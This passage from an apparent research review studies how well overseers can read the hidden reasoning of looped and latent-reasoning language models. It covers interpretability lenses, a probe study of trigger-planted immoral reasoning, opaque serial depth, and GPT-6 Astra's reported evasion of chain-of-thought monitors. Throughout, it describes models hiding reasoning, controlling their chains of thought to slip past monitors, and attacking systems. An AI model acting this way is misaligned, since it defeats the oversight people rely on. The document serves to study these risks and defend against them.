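A stays in the lead although every score changes. The changes differ by up to 3, more than A's lead of 1 over B at the middle loop, so their size alone can't guarantee that A will stay ahead. But C, the only answer to gain on A, started too far behind to catch up. By comparing each answer's gain with the gap it had to close, Luo and Yu could confirm much sooner that the choice would hold, by an average of 22.5% to 34.4% of the total number of loops. They tested only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks, and the method needs the final scores, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop.

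Later readouts can also be worse than earlier ones. You et al. found that in their Huginn-style version of Qwen3-1.7B, predictions for 15.9% of tokens were noticeably worse after the last loop than after the first.

### Intermediate results in Huginn and Ouro

A readable prediction doesn't show that a model works through a problem one step per loop. To look for these steps, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* gave Huginn short calculations and told it to answer without writing any working. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that calculates in order should first favour 6 and then 7. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the study tracked how highly the intermediate result and the final answer ranked after each loop. Both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer ahead from the start. In most examples, the intermediate result briefly ranked higher around the sixth loop, which might reflect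 some use of it.

The result depended heavily on the layer and the decoding tool. When the researchers sent the state that had produced "friendships" under the logit lens through Huginn's closing layers, they got the numbers 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. An earlier layer gave numbers under the logit lens and words such as "clarification" through the closing layers. Huginn's answer has to pass through the layer that looked like nonsense under the logit lens, so a state can be essential to the answer even when a tool can't read it.

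Huginn also got only 19% of the full set of calculations right. On GSM8K without written steps, increasing the loops from 4 to 32 raised its score only from 3.1% to 4.9%. Huginn is a poor model in which to look for hidden steps because it can hardly solve multi-step problems in its hidden states.

Wang and Reid found clearer intermediate results, mainly in Ouro-2.6B. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. As *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains, this lens transforms the hidden state before the output layer converts it into token scores. The transformation is a matrix of average effects:

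J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h(source)

decoded words = highest token scores for J × h(source)

Here h(source) is the state being read and h(target) is a later state. J records how small changes in h(source) affect h(target), averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. The logit lens assumes that an early layer represents words in the same way as the last layer, while the Jacobian lens estimates how the model would carry the information forward.

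In one test, Ouro had to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens showed words such as "boots" and "shoe" in the first loop. In the second it showed "Italy", which wasn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remained in the third and fourth. A similar prompt was about the currency that country used before 2002. "Euro" was strongest in the second loop and then weakened while "Italy" grew stronger, and Ouro correctly named the lira. So an overseer could see an intermediate result that the model didn't write and an alternative that it rejected.

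The results for Huginn are similar to those of *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. Both studies find that Huginn's answer becomes readable early, and neither finds a regular sequence of steps leading to it. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop onwards, but Tokyo is the final answer, and the intermediate result would be Japan. On the question about the currency before 2002, Italy hardly appeared in Huginn's states, and the model wrongly answered the euro.

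Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back in at every loop, so Wang and Reid could also replace it partway through with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change after 12 of the 16 loops. The old answer faded within about two loops. Huginn thus keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt, and the later loops do not rely on a stored "Tokyo" from the third loop.

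In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild its content, so an edit lasts only if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop. An edit made in only one loop can therefore fail even if the content matters.

The choice of lens can also hide content. When Wang and Reid used Ouro's final state as the target, the lens decoded only punctuation in the first three loops. When they used the state at the end of each loop as the target, it decoded "Italy" from the second loop. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two loops before its target. An overseer using the wrong lens could conclude that the hidden steps had no meaningful content.

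Loops simplify one part of reading hidden steps, because a tool built for one loop can serve for others. Wang and Reid fitted lenses separately for two parts of Huginn's run, and the lenses were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1. The model's behaviour may also stay regular over long runs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Huginn's attention patterns remained very consistent over 128 loops on a problem where its hidden state kept circling without settling.

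### Probes for misaligned reasoning

An overseer may be able to detect a problem without decoding a whole line of reasoning, by using a probe, a small classifier that tests for one property in a hidden state. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested whether a probe could detect immoral reasoning in a Coconut-style GPT-2 model whose answer looked harmless.

The training data consisted of 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee added two artificial trigger tokens. T accompanies immoral reasoning, and O allows that reasoning to affect the answer. Training replaced the written reasoning in stages with continuous thoughts.

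| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The probe calculates

p(immoral reasoning) = σ(w · z + b)

where z is one continuous thought, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone. He then tested them on prompts with T alone and prompts with no trigger, where the answers look equally harmless.

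| Thought | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on harmless-looking answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy is above 88% for all the thoughts only in the training column, although the paper says this of transfer accuracy. On the harmless-looking answers, the probes work well on the first thought and poorly on the last. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral early and then suppresses it as it prepares a moral answer.

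A simpler explanation is that the probes detect the trigger. In both comparisons, one group of prompts contains T and the other doesn't. A trace of T in the first thought that fades over the next five would produce the same results without any immoral reasoning. The switch to immoral answers doesn't prove that the thoughts are responsible either, because the model could detect both triggers in the prompt when it writes its answer. Researchers could test this by swapping the thoughts between prompts while leaving the triggers in place. They could also add a third trigger unrelated to immoral reasoning and see whether the probes respond to it.

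Even a probe that truly detected immoral reasoning would need to be more than 89.4% accurate if such reasoning were rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 of 100,000 answers and the probe correctly classifies 89.4% of both immoral and harmless answers. The probe would catch about 89 of the 100 but also flag about 10,600 harmless answers, so only about one in 120 flagged answers would contain immoral reasoning. It might still help select answers for closer inspection.

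### Putting hidden states into sentences

A probe can detect only what its developer trained it to detect. A natural language autoencoder gives a more open-ended description of a hidden state. One language model describes the state in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards both models for close reconstructions, so it doesn't require examples of correct descriptions.

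A description can be wrong even when the hidden state can be closely reconstructed from it. The describing and reconstructing models could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry the information, or the description could omit a small part of the state that strongly affects the answer. The describing model may also fill gaps with plausible guesses.

Written reasoning is stronger evidence of how a model reached its answer than a description of its hidden states, provided the model has to use what it writes. If a model writes "42 + 20 = 62" and needs that subtotal, the token 62 is an input to the next step, and replacing it with 63 should change the answer. A description of a hidden state has no effect on the answer, so the model would give the same answer even if the description were wrong. Training can also change hidden states until their descriptions look harmless while the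 computation stays the same. This would be harder with a model that can't solve a problem without writing its steps, because leaving out a necessary step would also make it fail. Written reasoning may still contain many steps the model doesn't need, and this advantage doesn't apply to them.

Researchers can test a readout by putting it back into the model. With a natural language autoencoder, they can replace a hidden state with one reconstructed from its description and see whether the model still gives the same answer. They can then edit the description, for example by changing "Italy" to "France", reconstruct the state again and check whether the answer changes from the lira to the franc. For Ouro, they would have to repeat the replacement in every remaining loop, or the model might work out "Italy" again.

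## Opaque serial depth: how much reasoning can go unwritten

Decoding tools can't yet replace readable text, so overseers need to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard tasks a standard transformer has to write some of it down. Their argument has three premises:

1. Hard tasks, including the most dangerous ones, need long chains of dependent computation.
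2. A standard transformer can carry out a long enough chain only by writing intermediate results.
3. The text keeps roughly the meaning it has for people.

If all three hold, a monitor can learn something about a hard task by reading the model's reasoning.

### Which tasks force a model to write

Planning probably needs long chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A particular harmful plan could still be an easy case.

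Korbak and colleagues leave open whether causing the most serious harms requires difficult reasoning. A system with authority over large payments could do great damage with a single transfer, without a long chain of thought.

How much reasoning must be written also depends on the model. A model that can follow ten cup swaps in one forward pass has to write something to follow a hundred, but a better model that can follow fifty has to write less. Training can also move steps into the forward pass, as internalized chain of thought does. A fixed number of layers still limits unwritten computation, but fewer tasks require written reasoning as models improve.

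### Omitted causes and unreadable text

Models learn what words mean from human writing, but reinforcement learning that rewards only answers can weaken the link between a model's words and their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained this way drifted from legible English. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* mentions in passing that some Chinese models mix English and Chinese in their reasoning and that others develop a jargon. A monitor can translate mixed languages, but jargon may be harder to interpret.

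One way to test whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries a hidden code is to paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy the code, and see whether the model still solves the problem. The evidence so far is mixed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which rewording moderately lowered performance, partly because it removed hedging words. It also cites an Anthropic test in which training on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training on the original. Neither result rules out a hidden code in future models, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide computation in text undetectably.

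Readable text can also leave things out. If a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, the model may choose B for that reason and then write a justification that never mentions the professor. Korbak and colleagues cite four studies as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete account of how a model reaches its answer.

This is a strong objection to treating the text as an honest report, but the argument from necessity doesn't require honesty. A hint can influence an answer within one forward pass, so a model can use it without mentioning it. But a model can't follow a hundred swaps of the cups without writing down any of the intermediate orders. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stress tests that use this difference by giving models tasks they could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The models struggled to evade a monitor and still do the tasks well.

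Some models have also had trouble changing their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 was told not to use the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. These results are dated. After GPT-6 Astra's release, Sheffield and colleagues wrote that frontier models appear to have reasonably strong control over their written reasoning.

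The need to write out long reasoning also makes some information more likely to appear in the text than other information. A model that plans to sabotage a program may have to write down which files to change and in what order, but the decision to cause harm could fit in a single pass, so a monitor might see the plan without the motive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it includes the expected steps). Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of check useful but too weak to certify that the text is interpretable.

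### Measuring the longest unwritten chain

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do between readable points. Their measure, opaque serial depth, works as follows:

1. Describe the whole computation, across all its forward passes, as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each.
2. Mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and the written tokens.
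3. Find the longest path from one readable point to the next.

In symbols,

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

where fᵤ is the function that computes u from earlier readable points, and Depth is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit for that function. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of every possible input and its answer. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

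Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, because log₂ 8 = 3. Adding 1,152 numbers, the width of Gemma 3 1B, takes only 11 rounds. Depth therefore grows slowly with width and context length but much faster with the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Bound calculated by hand | Bound from automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
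| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator works from the model's code and takes seconds, but it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. For the 1B model, doubling the context length adds just 8 to the hand-calculated bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in other designs:

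| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | layers × (log context + log width) |
| Recurrent network | (layers + tokens) × log width |
| Continuous thoughts, if people can't read them | layers × thoughts × (log context + log width) |
| Text diffusion, if people can read the intermediate text | the depth of one pass |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | no limit set by layers, width or tokens |

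The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, because a test model with 11 billion active parameters had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is uneven because the test model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on 512 tokens, while Gemma's figure is for its maximum context.

### Redwood Research's rules for a readable step

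The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues set stricter rules, which first appeared on Redwood Research's blog in September 2026. A step counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It uses only tokens that had a meaning in that training, apart from a few with a fixed function, such as an end marker.
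- Developers haven't changed the model so that the tokens stand for another kind of data.
- Training doesn't send an error signal back through the step, as it does through a continuous thought.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought fails because its 64 tokens are new. The rule about other kinds of data closes a loophole: a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn each hidden state into text and back into a hidden state for the next pass. The system would appear to reason in words, but if the reconstruction were accurate enough, it would work like one that passes hidden states directly.

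The two groups disagree about soft tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as readable because they are still mixtures of known tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never received such mixtures in pretraining. For 1,000 soft tokens, this choice changes the opaque serial depth by a factor of 1,000.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

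depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each layer has four sums over the model's width, or over a feedforward network four times as wide, and one sum over the context. Comparing an attention query with a key takes another 7 rounds for a typical size of 128 numbers. The wider feedforward network adds 2 and the remaining operations about 8, which makes 17.

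In a model with 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 65,536 tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 11 + 16 + 17 = 77.

| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per written token | 48 × 77 | 3,696 |
| Four loops per written token | 4 × 3,696 | about 14,800 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 × 3,696 | about 22,200 |

The last row follows the paper's rule of multiplying by the number of latent steps. Counting the pass that reads the final thought would add another 3,696.

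Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had an opaque serial depth above 17,000. The looped version is four times as deep as the unlooped one but still below that figure. A model that used six continuous thoughts would exceed it, and one that used 1,000 would have a depth of about 3.7 million.

The two groups' figures aren't comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, the approximation gives 1,976 and Sheffield and colleagues' detailed count gives 1,954, both less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand. The newer method allows any operation on two 32-bit values to count as a single step, so it can merge operations that the older one counts separately.

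Developers can work out a model's opaque serial depth before training it, since the depth depends only on the design, the training method and how they plan to run the model. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish a policy on which designs could reduce monitorability, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. The policy would also state what evidence could show that a deeper design is still safe to monitor.

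### Loops, hidden channels and diffusion

A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same opaque serial depth as one that runs 64 separate layers once. With the width and context used above, both have a depth of 4,928. The measure doesn't depend on whether layers share weights, because reusing weights doesn't make the chain of computation longer. Looping is therefore no more opaque than adding layers, as long as the total number of layers run is the same.

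However, looping makes it easier to increase the total. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years, while running all the layers a second time doubles it immediately. For models with a variable loop count, they recommend tracking the maximum depth used in practice.

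A shared KV cache can remove the per-token limit on opaque depth. In the tests described earlier, Huginn ran its four core layers 16 times, and in one version each loop overwrote the same cache entry. The first loop at a new token could then read what the sixteenth loop had stored at the previous token. Over 100 tokens, a chain of computation could pass through about 6,400 layer applications, compared with 68 when every loop has its own entries. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that sharing the cache this way makes depth grow with the number of tokens. A low loop count therefore doesn't show that a looped model has low opaque depth.

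The Full-bandwidth Transformer gets a high count even though it writes every token in ordinary words, because its hidden-state channel carries information through the whole answer without writing it as text. With 1,000 written tokens, the 48-layer example would again reach about 3.7 million. This count is how much serial computation the design permits, and the small model described earlier seemed to use very little of it.

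Text diffusion models are harder to classify. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them at once, up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens and a soft token for each position to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the states between revisions are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16.

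To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues removed every token with a probability below 3% from the soft tokens. Benchmark scores stayed the same. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text.

The final text can still omit a necessary step. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it. An overseer would have to save the intermediate versions to see the 3.

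These results support the lower figure for DiffusionGemma as it is now. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make its intermediate states much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues class the design as deep because pretraining didn't clearly link the soft tokens it passes between revisions to material people understand. They also doubt that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning, and expect such tools to work less well on larger models.

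### What the measure misses

Low opaque depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, text still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish, because they wanted a measure that developers could determine before training. Even clear intermediate text may not explain a result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model that changes "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", which shows a reader that the answer changed but not why.

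Depth is also a weak guide to ability. By the same approximation, GPT-2 Small has a depth of about 800, so six continuous thoughts bring it to about 4,800, more than the 48-layer model's 3,696. Yet GPT-2 still gets most grade-school maths problems wrong. Training can also teach a model to solve harder problems in one pass without changing its depth. Developers therefore also need to test what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning.

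Unwritten computation can also grow in breadth. If many agents exchanged hidden states instead of text, they could do far more unwritten computation together, even if the longest serial chain hardly changed. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Finally, operations that do little computation can inflate the count. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers runs two normalization procedures with a depth of about 100 each, which adds about 12,200 in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning of its own. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this is a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 also has an unusually high count for its number of layers, but its extra depth comes from attention layers that update a running state as they process the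 input. The researchers consider this depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

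## GPT-6 Astra and the evidence from frontier models

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the opaque serial depth of GPT-6 Astra, because the company hasn't published the model's design. People who dispute whether Astra hides its reasoning therefore rely on an anonymous source, short statements from OpenAI staff and safety test results.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. The report's source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst thing yet to happen to AI safety.

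Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't say whether Astra is looped. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to admitting that Astra is looped. Pachocki also said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, but the company doesn't appear to have formally confirmed looping or given a loop count since. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

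Pachocki's figure is consistent with a wide range of depths, with or without reused layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 100, Astra could have anywhere from 50 to 200 layer applications per token, and 200 could mean 50 layers run four times or 200 separate layers run once. The figure also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had 50 layer applications and Astra had 200, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, even though depth would have quadrupled in one generation.

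A doubling of depth since GPT-4 would not be unusual in itself. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra, and Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary scaling to double depth every three to four years.

### How easily the loop count could rise

After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained Astra to use many loops but was running it with only a few. If so, OpenAI could increase the model's unwritten reasoning by changing a setting, whereas making an ordinary model deeper means adding layers and training them. Greenblatt also feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, as did his colleague Buck Shlegeris. Several experts told Kahn that this precedent worried them more than Astra's own reasoning did.

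Open looped models partially support this argument. Huginn could run with twice its average training loop count, but Parcae gained little from loops beyond its own training average, and several developers settled on two loops. Raising Astra's loop count would therefore probably help only if OpenAI had trained it with high counts or was willing to train it further. The open models are all much smaller than a frontier model, though, and a larger model might make better use of extra loops.

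Raschka sees looping as another way to add depth and doubts that it contributes much to hiding Astra's reasoning. He attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data. In OpenAI's benchmark results, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, but Raschka argues that this does not necessarily mean it does more of its reasoning in hidden states. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna. A more capable model can use fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

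This explanation may be right, but it doesn't help an overseer much. A monitor has less to read whether the trace is short because the model made no mistakes or because it did some of the steps in its hidden states. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If looping shortens the traces, OpenAI could use fewer loops, but if greater capability shortens them, every better model will have the same problem.

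### What the system card measured

OpenAI published Astra's test results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card at length in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested three automated monitors: one read the chain of thought, one read the model's actions, and one read both. The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than it had with earlier models, while the one that read only actions did better. OpenAI uses the combined monitor in practice, and Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there and the first author of the 2025 position paper, said that it still worked reliably.

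OpenAI also measured chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about the wording or content of its reasoning. For example, the model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, from a set of more than 13,000 tasks:

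| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The 0.3% reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on reasoning of 10,000 characters, and control is harder to maintain over longer text.

Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that it has to write down. In one test, it had to solve an extra maths problem without a monitor noticing. A combined monitor that was looking for such problems found the reasoning every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model can also benefit from writing notes that look innocent. OpenAI's conclusion holds only if a harmful task requires written steps that reveal its purpose.

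Weaker monitoring also makes Astra's other safety results harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. The flag counts alone don't show whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more. If each model misbehaved 100 times, a monitor that caught 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's would report half as many flags for Astra. Since the combined monitor also has access to actions, its detection rate may have fallen much less than this, or not at all.

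### Why the system card can't identify the cause

Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architectural changes and training that directly targeted the chain of thought. Mowshowitz accepts that capability accounts for much of the decline but thinks the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. He also notes that the drop is concentrated in tests where a reader would object to what the model was thinking. He suspects that recurrent depth contributed, along with training data that now contains many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

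The system card can't settle this because it compares finished models, and Astra probably differs from Sol in its size, data and reinforcement learning as well as in any looping. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in looping and give both the same tests.

Looping may not explain all of the controllability results. Control had already risen more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but the reports of looping are about Astra. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 36.1% in a March 2026 study. Mowshowitz suggests that Claude models have had more control because Anthropic accidentally trained on their chains of thought, a cause unrelated to looping.

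Looping bears more directly on what a model can do without writing, because it adds computation before every token. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra could solve maths problems without writing out its reasoning. Mowshowitz puts the result at about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes he would have expected from Astra's general ability. AISI warned that its testing time was limited and that Astra may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the estimate.

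### Layers and no-CoT time horizons

The 30 minutes is a no-CoT time horizon. To estimate one, researchers record how long people take to solve various problems, make the model answer the same problems immediately, and find the human solving time at which the model is right half the time. Redwood Research earlier estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Redwood also found that the horizon doubled roughly once a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take more than three years. But the two estimates come from different tests, so part of the gap may be due to differences in the problems.

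The Redwood Research study also compared open-weight models with different numbers of layers. In these models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon. As a formula,

horizon ∝ layers^k, where k = log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6

If this relationship were causal and a repeated layer counted as much as a new one, doubling a model's depth would make its horizon about six times as long.

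Both assumptions are doubtful. The researchers say that several confounders affected the comparison and that they have little confidence in the exact number. Model size is an obvious confounder. If depth grows with the fourth root of active parameters, as Sheffield and colleagues found for open models, a model with 1.3 times as many layers typically has about 2.9 times as many active parameters (1.3⁴). Larger models also tend to train on more data, so the longer horizon could come from depth, size or data. In tests by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, running a layer again improved predictions much less than adding a separate layer, so loops would probably lengthen the horizon by less than the formula suggests.

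A longer horizon doesn't directly make a model better at escaping oversight. Joey Yudelson used the horizon estimates to roughly estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests. That figure is at least as uncertain as the relationship between layers and horizons.

### OpenAI's study of four causes

In his September reply, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and said that it was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture, which he promised to write about. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The study covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according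 to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

The researchers used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and chain-of-thought controllability. Monitoring can fail in a different way with each, since a model with high no-CoT capability may leave out reasoning it doesn't need to write, and a model with high controllability may be able to alter the reasoning it does write. The two don't have to rise together. GPT-5.5 could solve many three-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, but it had almost no control over the reasoning it wrote.

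**Pretraining** affects no-CoT capability. A base model, which has only been pretrained, reasons better without writing when it predicts text better (has lower perplexity). This is expected, because a direct answer is the model's prediction of the text that follows the question. draganover collects further evidence that the relationship is consistent across models. Companies pretrain models largely to improve their predictions, so successful pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary, whether or not the model has loops.

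Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to **architecture** also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A design could do this by adding depth or by lowering perplexity for the same training compute, as looping did in *SMELT*. Pachocki's claim in September can still be right, since monitorability could be declining for other reasons, but the result makes it harder to rule out architecture as part of the explanation for Astra.

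Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which is a change from earlier results. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning did not appear to make models harder to monitor. The March 2026 study, by OpenAI and three universities, found that models generally struggled to control their reasoning. The Decoder reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Reinforcement learning could both increase and reduce controllability, because it can reward many different things. Training a model to solve maths problems does not reward it for following instructions about its wording, whereas training on other tasks might teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning.

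**Model-generated data** can increase controllability too. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so if an older model can control its reasoning, a new one might learn to do so from its examples. Sheffield and colleagues have a similar concern about designs that reason in hidden states. They suggest that companies disclose when they use a model with high opaque depth to train another, because a shallow model might inherit some of the deep one's problems.

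The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as companies scale up the models. They also call both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their reasoning did not always evade monitors more successfully, and that being able to change the reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive. It is unclear from the study's summary how much of Astra's decline came from each of the four causes, so the dispute over looping remains unresolved.

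### Whether written reasoning is worth relying on

Some people think written reasoning is too fragile to base a safety strategy on. Zvi Mowshowitz supports efforts to preserve it, but expects that within a year it will no longer do what OpenAI currently needs it to do. Consistent with this view, he notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, commenting on the next model's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

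Reading the chain of thought can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each violation. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, and other studies have found that written reasoning helps monitors catch problems they would otherwise miss.

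Despite these weaknesses, written reasoning has been useful for investigating incidents. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that OpenAI and outside evaluators relied on chains of thought to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For example, if a reader thinks two possible outputs are equally likely, and the reasoning makes the reader certain which will follow, it provides one bit.

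The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after different kinds of training, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been degraded in this way. These were test models, so the results don't show that the method would work on a model like Astra. A monitor can also predict an output from reasoning that doesn't give the model's real motive.

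### Disclosure and limits

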